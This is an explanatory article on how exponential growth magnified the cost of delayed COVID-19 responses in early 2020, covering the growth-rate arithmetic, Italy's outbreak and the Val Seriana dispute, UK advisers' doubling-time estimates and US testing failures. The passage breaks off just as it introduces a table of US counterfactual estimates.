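# Exponential outbreak growth and the cost of response delay in early COVID-19

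## How a delay multiplies harm while infections are doubling

COVID-19, the disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2, surfaced in Wuhan, China, in December 2019, and the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020. Hardly anyone had immunity and there was no vaccine, so governments relied on keeping people apart. They closed schools and restaurants, banned gatherings, and asked people to stay at home before ordering them to. Italy brought in a national lockdown (a legally binding stay-at-home order with closures) on 9 March, Spain on 15 March and the UK on 23 March. A two-week delay mattered far more than it does in most areas of policy, because infections in March 2020 were doubling every few days. A government that spent two weeks deciding ended up with an outbreak many times the size of the one it had started with.

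Estimating the harm from such a delay requires comparing what happened with a counterfactual, a modelled history in which only the date of the measures changes. Because the earlier lockdown never happened, every figure for the deaths it would have prevented comes from a model. A short calculation accounts for much of what those models produce.

### Growth rate, doubling time and R

Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, estimated that each day's new confirmed cases in England were 1.21 times the previous day's before the first measures took effect. If new infections grow at the same rate, the growth rate, r, is the natural logarithm of 1.21, about 0.19 per day, and infections multiply by e^(rt) over t days. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, or 3.6 days. The weekly growth factor, which is how many times larger the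 outbreak gets in a week, is e^(7r), or 3.8.

Estimating r requires no theory of how the disease spreads, because exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale and r is its slope. Testing missed most infections in early 2020, but this matters little if the ascertainment rate (the share of infections that testing confirms) stays constant. If it stays at one in ten, confirmed cases are a tenth of infections but grow at the same rate, as Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Challenges in control of COVID-19* when defending their own estimates. An ascertainment rate that changes from week to week bends the line. The choice of dates can also distort the estimate. Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, fits curves to a simulated epidemic and finds that chance strongly affects the slope when there are only a few weeks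 of data, while a longer period includes weeks when growth has already begun to slow. He knows of no reliable way to choose which weeks to fit.

Public discussion focused mainly on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people one infected person infects. R0 is its value before immunity or precautions. An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1, but R doesn't measure how fast this happens. An R of 2 means that infections double with each generation of cases (Parag, Thompson and Donnelly, 2022, *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*), and a generation might last two days or ten years. Calculating speed from R requires the generation interval, the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. Steinegger, Granell and colleagues (2023) used a mean of 5.2 days for the first wave in Spain in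 *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*.

If every generation interval had the same length G, infections would multiply by R every G days, so R = e^(rG). With a growth rate r of 0.19 per day and G of 5.2 days, R is 2.7. Real intervals vary, and quick transmissions contribute more than their share to growth, so a smaller R can produce the same curve. R is about 2.6 with the spread of intervals that Steinegger and colleagues used, and 2.0 in the simplest textbook model, where R = 1 + rG. These estimates differ only in their assumptions about timing, since the case counts are the same. Pellis and colleagues found that a growth rate of 0.25 per day was compatible with an R anywhere from 2 to 5, depending above all on how much people transmit before they have symptoms. The same R can also fit different growth rates. An early paper on the Chinese outbreak derived an R0 of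 2.2 from a doubling time of 7.4 days, and Pellis and colleagues show that shorter generation intervals would give the same R0 for an epidemic doubling every 3.5 days.

Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, call R the strength of an epidemic and r its speed. Strength determines how much transmission has to stop, which is half when R is 2 and three quarters when R is 4. Speed is the one that matters for estimating the harm from a delay.

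### The compartment model

Most epidemic models build on a simple one that divides the population into four compartments. Susceptible people have no immunity. Exposed people have caught the virus but cannot pass it on yet. Infectious people can pass it on, and recovered people can neither catch nor spread it. Modellers call this the SEIR model, after the initials, and call the version without the exposed stage SIR. The number of susceptible people who become exposed each day is proportional to the number of infectious people multiplied by the fraction of the population still susceptible. Exposed people become infectious after a few days on average, and infectious people recover after a few more.

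Infections grow exponentially while nearly everyone is susceptible, because twice as many infectious people cause twice as many new infections, and the newly infected soon become infectious themselves. Ma shows that in the SIR model, if an infectious person transmits at a rate β per day and recovers at a rate γ, the growth rate r is β − γ and R0 is β/γ. With an average infectious period of five days (γ = 0.2) and β = 0.39, r is 0.19 per day and R0 is 1.95.

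The growth cannot last, because the virus runs out of people to infect. When only a fraction S of the population is susceptible, the growth rate drops to βS − γ, and it reaches zero when S falls to 1/R0, about half the population in this example. Spain remained far from that point in its first wave. The antibody survey that Steinegger and colleagues rely on estimated that about 5% of the country had caught the virus by the end of April 2020. Setting S to 0.95 in the example lowers r only slightly, from 0.19 to 0.17.

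### The share averted

Suppose a government's measures begin on day D. Infections grow at rate r until then, and afterwards follow whatever course the measures produce, perhaps a week of slower growth, then a peak and a long decline. Let i(D) be the number of new infections on day D. The number s days later is i(D) × M(s), where M(s) is the ratio of that day's new infections to day D's.

Now move the whole sequence of measures T days earlier and leave everything else alone. The measures meet an outbreak that has had T fewer days to grow, so they start from i(D) × e^(−rT). If they work as they did before, M(s) is the same, and new infections s days after the earlier start are i(D) × e^(−rT) × M(s). Every point on the curve after the measures is smaller by the factor e^(rT). The infections from before the measures shrink by that factor too, since under exponential growth the running total rises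 in step with the daily count. The whole wave is therefore e^(rT) times smaller, and the share of infections averted is

1 − e^(−rT).

M(s) has dropped out. A strict lockdown and a milder one lead to very different totals, but moving either of them by a week changes its own total in the same proportion, and that proportion depends on nothing except r and T. (A count on a fixed calendar date gives the early mover T extra days of the declining tail, so published shares can differ a little from the formula.)

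Steinegger and colleagues state the same result in terms of doubling times. Shifting the entire response by one doubling time changes infections, hospital admissions and deaths by a factor of two, provided R was initially constant. Contreras, Dönges and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Pandemics*, count in generations instead. A response that comes k generations late has to control an outbreak about R^k times larger. If all generation intervals have the same length G, the two versions are equivalent, because R^k = e^(rkG) and kG is the delay in days.

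When infections grow 21% a day, they multiply by 3.8 in one week and by 14.4 in two. Acting a week earlier therefore averts 74% of infections, and acting two weeks earlier averts 93%. In a wave that ends with 100,000 infections, measures a week sooner would have held the total to about 26,000 and two weeks sooner to about 7,000, while measures a week later would have let it reach 380,000. Although each week of delay multiplies infections by the same factor, the last week adds the most, about 74,000 of the 100,000, compared with about 19,000 in the week before it.

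Harm compounds in simulations that move measures by only a day or two. *Analysis and prediction of the coronavirus disease epidemic in China* uses a model that follows individual people. Delaying the country's interventions by one day raises confirmed cases by 15 March by 32%, and delaying them by two days raises cases by 73%, close to the 74% that two daily increases of 32% would produce. For the German state of Baden-Württemberg, *Estimating the Effects of Public Health Measures by SEIR(MH) Model* shifts the date on which phone data show movement falling and holds the severity of the lockdown fixed. Moving that date one day earlier gives 24% fewer infections than the baseline of 54,646, and moving it one day later gives 34% more. Each day of delay therefore multiplies infections by nearly the same factor, since the baseline is 1.32 times the lower total and the higher total is 1.34 times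 the baseline. Over a full week the effect is somewhat smaller than pure compounding would produce. Moving the date seven days earlier cuts infections 5.9-fold, whereas seven daily steps of 1.32 would cut them about 7-fold.

Because r sits in an exponent, modest errors in it turn into large errors in the cost of waiting. Pellis and colleagues fitted confirmed cases across Europe and found doubling times, before measures slowed the spread, of 2.2 to 4.3 days, with an average just under 3. The papers that dominated the early literature gave 5 to 7 days. The formula gives these results across that range:

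| Doubling time | r per day | Weekly growth factor | Averted, one week earlier | Averted, two weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 days (fastest in Europe) | 0.32 | 9.1 | 89% | 99% |
| 3 days (European average) | 0.23 | 5.0 | 80% | 96% |
| 3.6 days (daily growth of 1.21) | 0.19 | 3.8 | 74% | 93% |
| 4.3 days (slowest in Europe) | 0.16 | 3.1 | 68% | 90% |
| 7.4 days (early estimate from China) | 0.09 | 1.9 | 48% | 73% |

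With a doubling time of 7.4 days, acting two weeks earlier reduces the size of an outbreak about as much as acting one week earlier does with a doubling time of 3.6 days. Someone who trusted the 7.4-day estimate would have expected a week's delay to roughly double the outbreak, but at the average European doubling time, a week's delay made it five times larger. The 7.4-day estimate came with an R0 of 2.2, which looked compatible with the faster epidemic too.

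HIV is the extreme case. Dushoff and Park estimate from infections among pregnant women in South Africa in the 1990s that the epidemic grew at about 0.45 per year, doubling about every 18 months. On their assumptions, its R could have been above 4 if little transmission happened soon after infection. That would make HIV "stronger" than COVID-19 by many estimates. Yet starting a response to HIV one week earlier averts less than 1% of infections.

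### Four conditions

The formula calculates what would have happened if the entire response had come earlier or later and the growth rate before it had stayed the same. It leaves out anything else that might change with the date, and it gives the right answer only under four conditions.

The factor e^(rT) assumes that infections grow exponentially at a constant rate r from day D − T to day D. If immunity had already slowed the spread by day D, the true factor is smaller. A smooth curve also poorly describes an outbreak of only a handful of people, because whether it takes off or dies out depends on chance.

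Keeping M(s) unchanged also assumes that the measures would work as well at the earlier date as they did at the later one. That depends partly on whether people comply. Contreras and colleagues describe a "prevention paradox" in which few people know anyone who is ill while control is succeeding, so they can mistake the absence of illness for proof that the authorities overreacted. People asked to lock down earlier would have seen less illness, so they may be less willing to comply.

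The formula gives the effect of a lockdown's date only if people would not have acted anyway, because it shifts everything that slowed the epidemic, including voluntary distancing (people reducing their contacts without any legal obligation). In Spain, phone data show trips falling from 10 March, five days before the national lockdown. If a counterfactual moves the lockdown but leaves that earlier decline in place, the lockdown's date matters less than the formula implies, because growth in the days it moves was already below r.

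The last condition is that the infections are prevented, not just postponed to a later wave. Measures that slow an epidemic without bringing R below 1 mostly shift it in time, as Contreras and colleagues note. *Time, space and social interactions* considers two identical countries that impose the same partial lockdown on different dates while infections are still growing exponentially. The country that acts earlier goes through the same epidemic, only later. Strong measures can also just postpone infections if they are temporary. A postponed infection counts as averted only if something else, such as another round of measures or a vaccine, prevents it before it happens. *Analytical estimation of maximum fraction of infected individuals with one-shot non-pharmaceutical intervention* (2021) models a population with an R0 of 2 that has a single 60-day intervention and takes no further precautions.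 Total infections are lowest with an intermediate start date. If the intervention is strong and long enough, the best time to start is when about 30% of the population has already had the disease, and the final total is then close to half the population. By a much later start date, most of the infections have already happened, while after a much earlier start, nearly everyone is still susceptible when the 60 days end and the epidemic begins again.

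## Northern Italy, and what other European governments made of it

On 20 February 2020 doctors in Codogno, a small town in Lombardy, found the coronavirus in a critically ill young man who had not travelled to an affected area and had no known link to anyone infected. Until then Italy had confirmed three cases, all in people who had come from Wuhan. The Codogno patient was the first sign that the virus was spreading inside the country, and Italy soon had the first large outbreak in Europe. Italy locked down 18 days after the Codogno diagnosis. Spain followed six days after Italy, France eight and the UK fourteen, so each had some time to watch a similar but more advanced epidemic before locking down.

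### From Codogno to the national lockdown

Tests on the man's contacts soon found more infections in nearby towns. *Coordination and Health Policy* reports that some Italian scientists called the virus "nothing more than a flu" until the first death, on 21 February. On 23 February the government sealed off ten municipalities in the province around Codogno and one in the neighbouring region of Veneto. More than 50,000 people lived in these "red zones", according to *Potential short-term outcome of an uncontrolled COVID-19 epidemic in Lombardy, Italy*. Schools and universities closed across the north. By 24 February Italy had officially counted 229 cases and 7 deaths.

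That count missed most of the outbreak. *Epidemiological characteristics of COVID-19 cases and estimates of the reproductive numbers* (Riccardo, Ajelli and colleagues, 2020) reports that in 819 of the 98,716 cases Italy had confirmed by the end of March, symptoms had begun before 20 February, the earliest on 28 January. The virus had therefore been spreading undetected for at least three weeks. The paper's estimate of the doubling time in Lombardy is 2.7 days, with a range of 2.2 to 3.5. At that rate, infections would multiply about 200 times in three weeks, although early growth was probably less regular.

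Restrictions then widened in steps. On 4 March, with 3,089 cases and 107 deaths recorded, the government closed every school in the country and banned large gatherings. It locked down Lombardy on 8 March and all of Italy on 9 March. By then, Pellis and colleagues note, the country had recorded 7,375 cases and 366 deaths. Deaths had more than tripled since 4 March. A further decree on 11 March shut restaurants, bars and most shops, and Riccardo and colleagues treat that date as the start of the lockdown.

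The early measures seem to have slowed the virus. Riccardo and colleagues estimate that R in Lombardy peaked at around 3 in the week of 17 to 23 February and fell steadily from 24 February, once the red zone was in force. Some of the fall may have come from people voluntarily changing their behaviour in response to alarming news that week. Infections still kept growing, because the virus had already spread undetected for three weeks.

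Pellis and colleagues estimate that a measure took about nine days to change the case figures, because an infected person took about five days to develop symptoms and about four more to reach hospital. If cases doubled every three days, they could double three times in that period. A government that closed schools and waited to see whether it had worked could therefore be facing an outbreak eight times larger by the time it knew.

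### Alzano and Nembro

The most bitter dispute in Italy concerns Alzano Lombardo and Nembro, two towns that nobody sealed off in the Val Seriana, a valley near Bergamo. The hospital at Alzano confirmed its first two cases on 23 February, closed, and reopened a few hours later. AGI's *Inchiesta Covid Conte Speranza e Fontana indagati a Bergamo* (2023) reports that prosecutors alleged the hospital reopened for no good reason and without disinfection.

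An order of the Tribunale di Brescia (2023), the court that handled the case against ministers and officials, describes what prosecutors alleged happened over the following days. The government's scientific committee met five times between 26 February and 1 March and judged that conditions did not justify a red zone in the valley. Attilio Fontana, the president of Lombardy, wrote to the prime minister on 27 and 28 February, in substance asking him to keep the existing measures. By 3 March the committee had changed its mind and proposed closing off the two towns. According to Blitz Quotidiano, 250 police arrived two days later to close them off but never did. Lombardy's lockdown began five days after the committee's proposal, long enough for the outbreak to double nearly twice at the regional rate.

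Prosecutors claimed that a red zone from 27 February would have meant 4,148 fewer deaths in the province of Bergamo. The estimate compares the province's recorded excess mortality with a counterfactual in which the closure began earlier. Only 163 of those deaths were in Alzano and Nembro. The rest of the estimate depends on how much closing the valley would have protected people outside it, and the virus had already been spreading in Lombardy for weeks.

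In June 2023 judges cleared the former prime minister Giuseppe Conte and the former health minister Roberto Speranza after finding no evidence connecting the deaths to the missing red zone, according to The Local's *Italy’s ex-PM and health minister cleared in Covid investigation* (2023). They also thought an immediate extension would have been unreasonable, and found nothing to show that anyone had told Conte about the two towns before 2 March (ANSA, 2023). The last strand of the inquiry was dismissed in December 2024, according to Espansione TV's *Inchiesta gestione Covid archiviato anche l'ultimo filone* (2024). A criminal court has to connect particular deaths to particular omissions, which is very hard in an epidemic, so the rulings leave open whether closing the valley earlier would have saved lives. The arithmetic of doubling suggests it would have, but can't support a figure as exact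 as 4,148.

### How far behind Italy?

British advisers estimated how many weeks the UK was behind Italy, then repeatedly had to shorten the estimate. On 10 March, the day after Italy's national lockdown, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised the UK government, considered the country 4 to 5 weeks behind Italy on a similar curve, or 6 to 8 weeks if it brought in measures, according to *SAGE 14 minutes* (2020). It thought the UK had perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 cases, partly because intensive care units were treating infected patients who had not travelled. Minutes published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) show that the government's chief scientific adviser told ministers the gap was "approximately four weeks".

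Three days later SAGE realised that its data were 5 to 7 days late. *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020) records that the UK had more cases than SAGE had thought and might be further along the curve, although SAGE left its estimate of the time to the peak broadly unchanged. *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020) shows that on 18 March it shortened the gap to 2 to 4 weeks, while still assuming that infections doubled every 5 to 7 days. Around 20 March a group of modellers in Manchester disagreed with both figures. In *UK covid-19 predictions*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues put the gap at two weeks and the doubling time at under three days. On the same day SPI-M-O, the government's modelling group, reported in its *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) that intensive care cases were doubling every 3 to 5 days. SAGE minutes of 23 March, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), narrow this to 3 to 4 days.

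| Date in 2020 | Who | Gap behind Italy | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | SAGE | 4 to 5 weeks | – |
| 18 March | SAGE | 2 to 4 weeks | 5 to 7 days |
| 20 March | Manchester modellers | 2 weeks | under 3 days |
| 20 March | SPI-M-O | – | 3 to 5 days (intensive care) |
| 23 March | SAGE | – | 3 to 4 days (intensive care) |
| 1 April | Pellis | 15 days | – |

The simplest way to estimate the time gap between two countries' outbreaks is to find when each reached the same number of cases. The UK had 1,950 confirmed cases on 17 March, and Italy had passed 2,000 on 2 March, fifteen days earlier. Pellis (2020) compared the whole curve in *Comparing interventions in Italy and UK*, a note to SAGE on 1 April, and shifted Italy's daily cases by 15 days to line them up with the UK's. The method assumes that both countries were finding a similar share of their infections. If the UK was finding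 only half as large a share as Italy, its outbreak was one doubling further along than its case count suggested, and the gap was about three days shorter.

An adviser can also estimate how far the UK is behind Italy by working out how many doublings separate the two countries and multiplying by the doubling time. The minutes of 10 March don't record how SAGE reached its figure, but this calculation shows how sensitive any such estimate is to the doubling time. Suppose Italy has 16 times as many infections as the UK, which is four doublings. The UK is then about three to four weeks behind if infections double every 5 to 7 days, but twelve days behind if they double every three days. Someone who assumed the slower growth would therefore have overestimated the time available, even if they knew exactly how many people were infected in each country.

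Estimates of when hospitals would fill contained the same error. According to a paper for the prime minister on 18 March, quoted in evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), London had 800 intensive care beds, with a little over 100 occupied by COVID-19 patients, and would run out in 15 days if numbers doubled every 5 to 6 days. Going from 100 to 800 takes three doublings, which is nine days if numbers double every three days.

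Many people started from a doubling time about twice the real one because their estimates came mostly from Wuhan. Pellis and colleagues suggested that huge numbers of people had left the city for the Chinese New Year and taken infections with them, so cases inside Wuhan grew more slowly than the virus was spreading. They called this a theory still to be checked. Their own early estimate of the growth rate was 0.18 per day for Wuhan and about 0.22 to 0.24 for China as a whole. They also noticed that Italy's doubling time had lengthened to 5.5 or 6 days with all its measures in place, which was close to the figure that modellers at Imperial College London were using for an epidemic with no measures.

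Spain and France had less time than the UK. Matched by case counts in the same way, Spain was about a week behind Italy in mid-March and France was eight or nine days behind. The Manchester group's charts showed the outbreaks in both countries growing at about the Italian rate, with new cases in Spain growing faster. Yet Spain allowed mass marches for International Women's Day on 8 March, the day Lombardy locked down, and France held the first round of its municipal elections on 15 March.

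### Later in the month, but not later on the curve

Italy had reported 463 deaths on the day of its national lockdown, more than Spain (about 290), France (about 175) or the UK (335) had reported on the day of theirs. Italy's toll was also the highest relative to population. These counts left out people who died without a test, and with deaths doubling every few days, a short reporting delay could change the ranking. Even so, they are not evidence that the other three countries let their outbreaks grow much larger than Italy's before acting.

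Pellis's aligned curves suggest the same for the UK. Italy closed all its schools on 5 March, which corresponds to 20 March on the British curve, the day British schools closed. Italy's lockdown on 9 March corresponds to 24 March, the first full day of Britain's. But Italy first responded at an earlier stage. It sealed off towns and closed northern schools on 22 and 23 February, when it had found only a small outbreak. Those dates correspond to 8 and 9 March in the UK, which closed no schools until 20 March. This is what Pellis and colleagues meant by saying that Italy had acted "some 10 days" earlier in relative time, although they add that Italy had not promoted social distancing as well.

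The UK took its main national measures at about the same stage of its outbreak as Italy, which had been caught by surprise, so it gained almost nothing from two weeks of warning. A lockdown on the same date as Italy's was never politically likely, but the stakes were high, since an outbreak could double five times in fifteen days, a 32-fold increase. Other governments did use the warning. India locked down on 24 March with 434 confirmed cases, and South Africa on 27 March with 927, just as it reported its first deaths. Pellis and colleagues thought that locking down this early might substantially improve these countries' chances of containing the virus, but could also do great social harm.

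### Reasons to think Italy was different

Some of the arguments for expecting another country to do better than Italy were sensible. Italy has an old population, and the disease was far more dangerous to the old. Of the 10,943 deaths that Riccardo and colleagues analysed, half were in people over 80 and none were in people under 30. A country with a younger population could reasonably expect fewer deaths from the same number of infections. But the age of the population has little to do with how fast infections double. A country where infections were half as deadly would reach Italy's death toll one doubling later, a delay of about three days.

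It was also reasonable to distrust Italy's figures for a while, though hospital data soon showed that the growth was real. Italy tested many people without symptoms in the sealed towns, which could make cases appear to grow faster than infections. Elsewhere it missed mild cases, which made the disease look deadlier than it was. Among people diagnosed before 4 March, 21.9% died. But Pellis and colleagues point out that hospital and intensive care admissions, which depend much less on who gets tested, grew about as fast as confirmed cases. Once those curves were available, it was still unclear how many Italians were infected, but doubts about testing no longer justified expecting slower growth at home.

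The argument from hospitals was weaker, because Lombardy is rich and its hospitals were overwhelmed anyway. A memoir in evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) describes how this changed its writer's attitude, because Italy was "a sophisticated, rich country on our doorstep". He concluded that if Italy had no option but to copy China, the UK would have to follow, and he would have to question his own prejudices about what was possible. A better-equipped health service could save more of its patients, but doubling the number of beds would delay the point at which they fill by only one doubling time.

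By the end of February, the least reasonable belief was that surveillance at home would catch the virus in time, because surveillance had just failed in Lombardy. Italy had looked mainly for severe cases and people with a connection to China, and had missed three weeks of spread. The UK was in much the same position. By mid-March it tested people with symptoms only if they went into hospital, so each confirmed case reflected an infection from nine or more days before, and a low case count was little evidence that few people were infected. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* concludes that limited testing and poor surveillance kept decision-makers from seeing how far the virus had spread, and that a widespread belief in the country's preparedness made this worse.

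### Misjudging exponential growth

Psychologists offer another explanation for slow responses, called exponential growth bias. People tend to project a growing quantity forward in nearly a straight line. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies that tested for this bias in Americans in the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days.

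In the first study, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose almost in a straight line and were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Participants underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%, and conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. This suggests that people had noticed the outbreak but failed to see how quickly it was growing.

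In the second study, randomly chosen participants received a short warning that people forget how the spread accelerates, and that cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses curved upwards more than those of the control group, and they were more supportive of social distancing (p = 0.019). In the third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then guessed the number 15 days ahead, which would be 32 times the current one. One group first had to write down an estimate for every third day. Its final guesses were 173% higher than those of people who estimated only the final number, and it was also more supportive of distancing and lockdown (p = 0.024).

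The third study is the most relevant to government because the control group had all the information it needed and still guessed far lower than people who worked through the steps. A minister given only today's case count and a doubling time could easily guess too low as well. Earlier research that Lammers and colleagues cite found the bias even in people with mathematical training and people paid for accurate answers.

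But these were volunteers filling in an online survey, with no staff, no models and no decision to make, and no study of this kind tested ministers. SAGE's main mistake was to assume the wrong doubling time. Its modellers knew that infections grow exponentially, and the chief scientific adviser told ministers that numbers would begin slowly and then increase quickly. Participants in the second study were told to expect a shorter doubling time than SAGE was assuming for the UK on 18 March. Exponential growth bias may help to explain why politicians and the public were slow to react to a forecast, but the British forecasts themselves predicted growth that was too slow, and the Wuhan data and the reporting lag explain that better.

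## The United States in February and March 2020: late data and late action

The United States confirmed its first case on 20 January 2020, a month before the diagnosis in Codogno, and declared a national emergency on 13 March. By 12 March it had counted 1,514 cases and 39 deaths among people who caught the virus inside the country. Perkins, Cavany and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating unobserved SARS-CoV-2 infections in the United States*, put the actual number of infections at around 100,000, with very wide uncertainty. Official counts lagged behind the epidemic in every country, but a failure of testing made the gap much wider in the United States.

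### From infection to the official figures

In the model that Perkins and colleagues use, people develop symptoms about 5 days after infection on average. Positive tests enter the case count about 6 days after symptoms begin, a delay estimated from 26 early American cases, and deaths occur about 18 days after symptoms begin. The case count therefore reflects infections from about 11 days earlier, and the death count those from about 23 days earlier. Hospital admissions lag infections by about 9 days, according to Pellis and colleagues' estimate for Europe, but most infected people never need a hospital.

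A measure takes even longer to show up in intensive care numbers than in case figures. *Dynamics of COVID-19 under social distancing measures are driven by transmission network* simulates an intervention that begins when about 1% of the population has caught the virus. Even if the intervention works perfectly, the number of critically ill patients takes about 15 days to peak. If it is 70% effective, the peak comes after about 30 days, so a governor watching intensive care numbers could think for a month that a successful measure had failed.

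Deaths are the hardest figure to miss, but an outbreak is already large by the time the first person dies. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 infections from deaths, confirmed cases, tests, and random surveys* uses an infection fatality rate of 0.68%, or one death for every 147 infections, and a mean of 23 days from infection to death. If every death came exactly 23 days after infection, the first would suggest that about 147 people had already caught the virus 23 days earlier. If infections doubled every three days, the total would have doubled 7.7 times since then, to about 30,000.

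That figure is too high because some people die sooner after infection than others. In a growing outbreak, recent infections far outnumber old ones, so the first death is likely to come sooner after infection than usual. With the spread of delays from infection to death in the Perkins model, the total falls to about 11,000. Half of those people caught the virus in the last three days, and most of these recent cases don't have symptoms yet.

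| Doubling time | Infections at the first death, if every death takes 23 days | With delays that vary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 30,000 | 11,000 |
| 5 days | 3,600 | 2,400 |
| 7.4 days | 1,300 | 1,000 |

These estimates are only orders of magnitude, since one death can come early or late by chance, and doctors may fail to recognise it as COVID-19. But even the 7.4-day doubling time from the early paper on China implies about a thousand infections. The first American deaths from local transmission were recorded on 29 February. Around that date, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting no more than 25 new cases a day.

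### The test kit

China published the virus's genome on 10 January, and CDC began developing a test within days. It gave the job to a research laboratory of two or three scientists that mainly studied the related diseases SARS and MERS and had no procedures for manufacturing test kits. On 15 January the lead scientist said the work needed about 20 more people. According to *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the health department's Office of Inspector General, about 13 came, some part-time. The lead scientist ended up managing the project while also working on every stage.

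CDC began sending kits to state public health laboratories on 5 February, before it had finished checking their quality. Staff were using about four versions of the quality control procedures, kept in two computer systems that didn't work together. Each laboratory had to verify the kit before using it on patients, and within days several reported that it gave positive signals in samples that contained no virus.

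The kit looked for three stretches of one viral gene. For each stretch, short pieces of DNA called primers start a copying reaction if the virus is present, and a probe lights up as the copies accumulate. *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus* (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), CDC's own investigation, found two faults. The ingredients for the first stretch had picked up traces of synthetic viral material while in a research laboratory for quality checks, and they gave false positives in 2% of reactions. The test for the third stretch had a design flaw. Its probe and one of its primers partly matched each other, so they could stick together and light up without any virus. This happened in 97% of reactions in the kit that Lee and colleagues tested. The ingredients for the second stretch never caused trouble.

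The remedy was to leave out the faulty part, and by the end of February the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, had told laboratories they could do so, according to Fierce Biotech's *Inspector general finds FDA's early COVID diagnostic policies*. CDC had sent out an improved kit by 28 February, 23 days after the first shipments. In 23 days, infections grow about 24-fold if they double every five days and about 200-fold if they double every three. Some state laboratories had verified the original kit and were using it, but many had to wait.

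### Who could test, and who could be tested

A test from another laboratory could have limited the damage, but the FDA had not authorised one. A new test needed an emergency use authorisation, which the FDA can grant on weaker evidence than it normally requires. CDC is usually the first to get one, and the FDA expected CDC's test to meet the country's early needs. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022) found that many laboratories could not use CDC's test for weeks, while the FDA had authorised no other. The FDA was also slow to notice how little testing was being done, partly because it had little contact with the public health laboratories. On 29 February it began letting qualified laboratories use their own tests before it had reviewed them.

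The FDA had reason to be cautious. When it relaxed its rules over the following months, some bad tests reached the market and it had to act against them. But in February the choice was often between an imperfect test and none, and the harm from having none grew every day.

The rules on who could have a test were just as damaging. Until 27 February, federal criteria covered only close contacts of confirmed cases and people who had recently travelled to China. These rules had the same gap as Italy's surveillance. If an infected traveller went undetected, nobody further down the chain of infection qualified for a test. The patient in Codogno wouldn't have qualified under them either.

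Scientists at the Seattle Flu Study found some of this hidden spread by testing without federal approval. They had been collecting nasal swabs from people with flu symptoms, and in late February they tested some of the swabs for the coronavirus. They found it in a teenager who had not travelled recently. The virus's genome closely resembled that of the virus from the first American patient, who lived in the same county, so researchers initially concluded that it had been spreading there since January. Later genetic studies pointed to a separate arrival in February. Either way, the teenager had caught the virus locally, and testing only travellers and known contacts couldn't have found the infection.

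### How many infections went uncounted

Perkins and colleagues simulated the American outbreak from 1 January to 12 March. They started it with imported infections, whose number they estimated from 153 known imported cases, and let each infection cause a random number of others, with an average R of 2.7. They adjusted two unknowns to fit the 39 deaths from local infections: the share of imported symptomatic infections that testing detected and the infectiousness of people without symptoms.

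The median simulation had 108,689 infections by 12 March, about 72 times the number of confirmed cases. The 95% interval is wide, from about 1,000 to 14 million, because the fit relies on a single number, 39 deaths, and R could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.9. The median is therefore a weak guide to the number of infections, but undercounting is much better supported. Infections exceeded confirmed cases in 96% of simulations and exceeded 10,000 in 82.5%.

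In the simulations, detection of local symptomatic infections was lowest on 24 February, at about 1.5%. It was below 10% for a median of 31 days, during which Perkins and colleagues think the country might still have been able to contain the virus. As testing expanded, detection rose to about 18% by 12 March. People already infected by then would account for a median of 827 more deaths, 21 times the number that had already occurred.

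Doctors' reports of flu-like illness provide another estimate, which doesn't depend on coronavirus tests. Silverman, Hupert and Washburne (2020), in *Using influenza surveillance networks to estimate state-specific prevalence of SARS-CoV-2*, found a March surge in such illness that flu could not explain and that was larger in states with more COVID-19 cases. If a third of infected people sought care, the surge corresponds to more than 8.7 million new infections in the three weeks from 8 March. Reaching that total by the end of the month from the Perkins median on 12 March would take more than six doublings in just over two weeks. That seems too fast once people had begun to stay at home, so either the earlier estimate is too low or the later one is too high. The one-third figure is an assumption, and frightening news may have sent more people than usual to the doctor.

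Noh and Danuser (2021), in *Estimation of the fraction of COVID-19 infected people in U.S. states*, found undercounting across the world, with actual cases 5 to 20 times the confirmed number in half of the 50 countries they studied. The United States stands out more for its timing, because it detected so few of its cases while its outbreak was small enough for detection to help most.

### Moving the response one or two weeks earlier

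The best-known estimate of the harm caused by the delay comes from Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman, disease modellers at Columbia University, in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*. They built a compartment model of all 3,142 American counties, linked by commuters and other travellers. They separated confirmed infections from unconfirmed ones, which they assumed were 64% as infectious. The 311 counties with the most cases each have their own transmission rate, and the other 2,831 share 16 rates, grouped by case numbers and population density.

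The three researchers ran many copies of the model and corrected them day by day against confirmed cases and deaths from 21 February to 3 May. Because of the reporting lag, they adjusted each day's transmission to match cases 9 days later and deaths 16 days later. This gave daily estimates of the transmission rate in each place and of the national ascertainment rate. The model needs no data on which measures a county took, or when, because the estimated transmission rates reflect any change in transmission, whatever its cause.

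For the counterfactual, Pei and colleagues shifted the whole sequence of transmission and ascertainment rates from 15 March onwards to start on 8 March or 1 March. They left the outbreak before the new start date unchanged and filled the gap at the end with their last estimated rates. The percentages below come from their May 2020 preprint. The abstract of the final paper in *Science Advances* gives no percentages, only the statement that "substantial cases and deaths" could have been averted. The last row is the national total minus New York.

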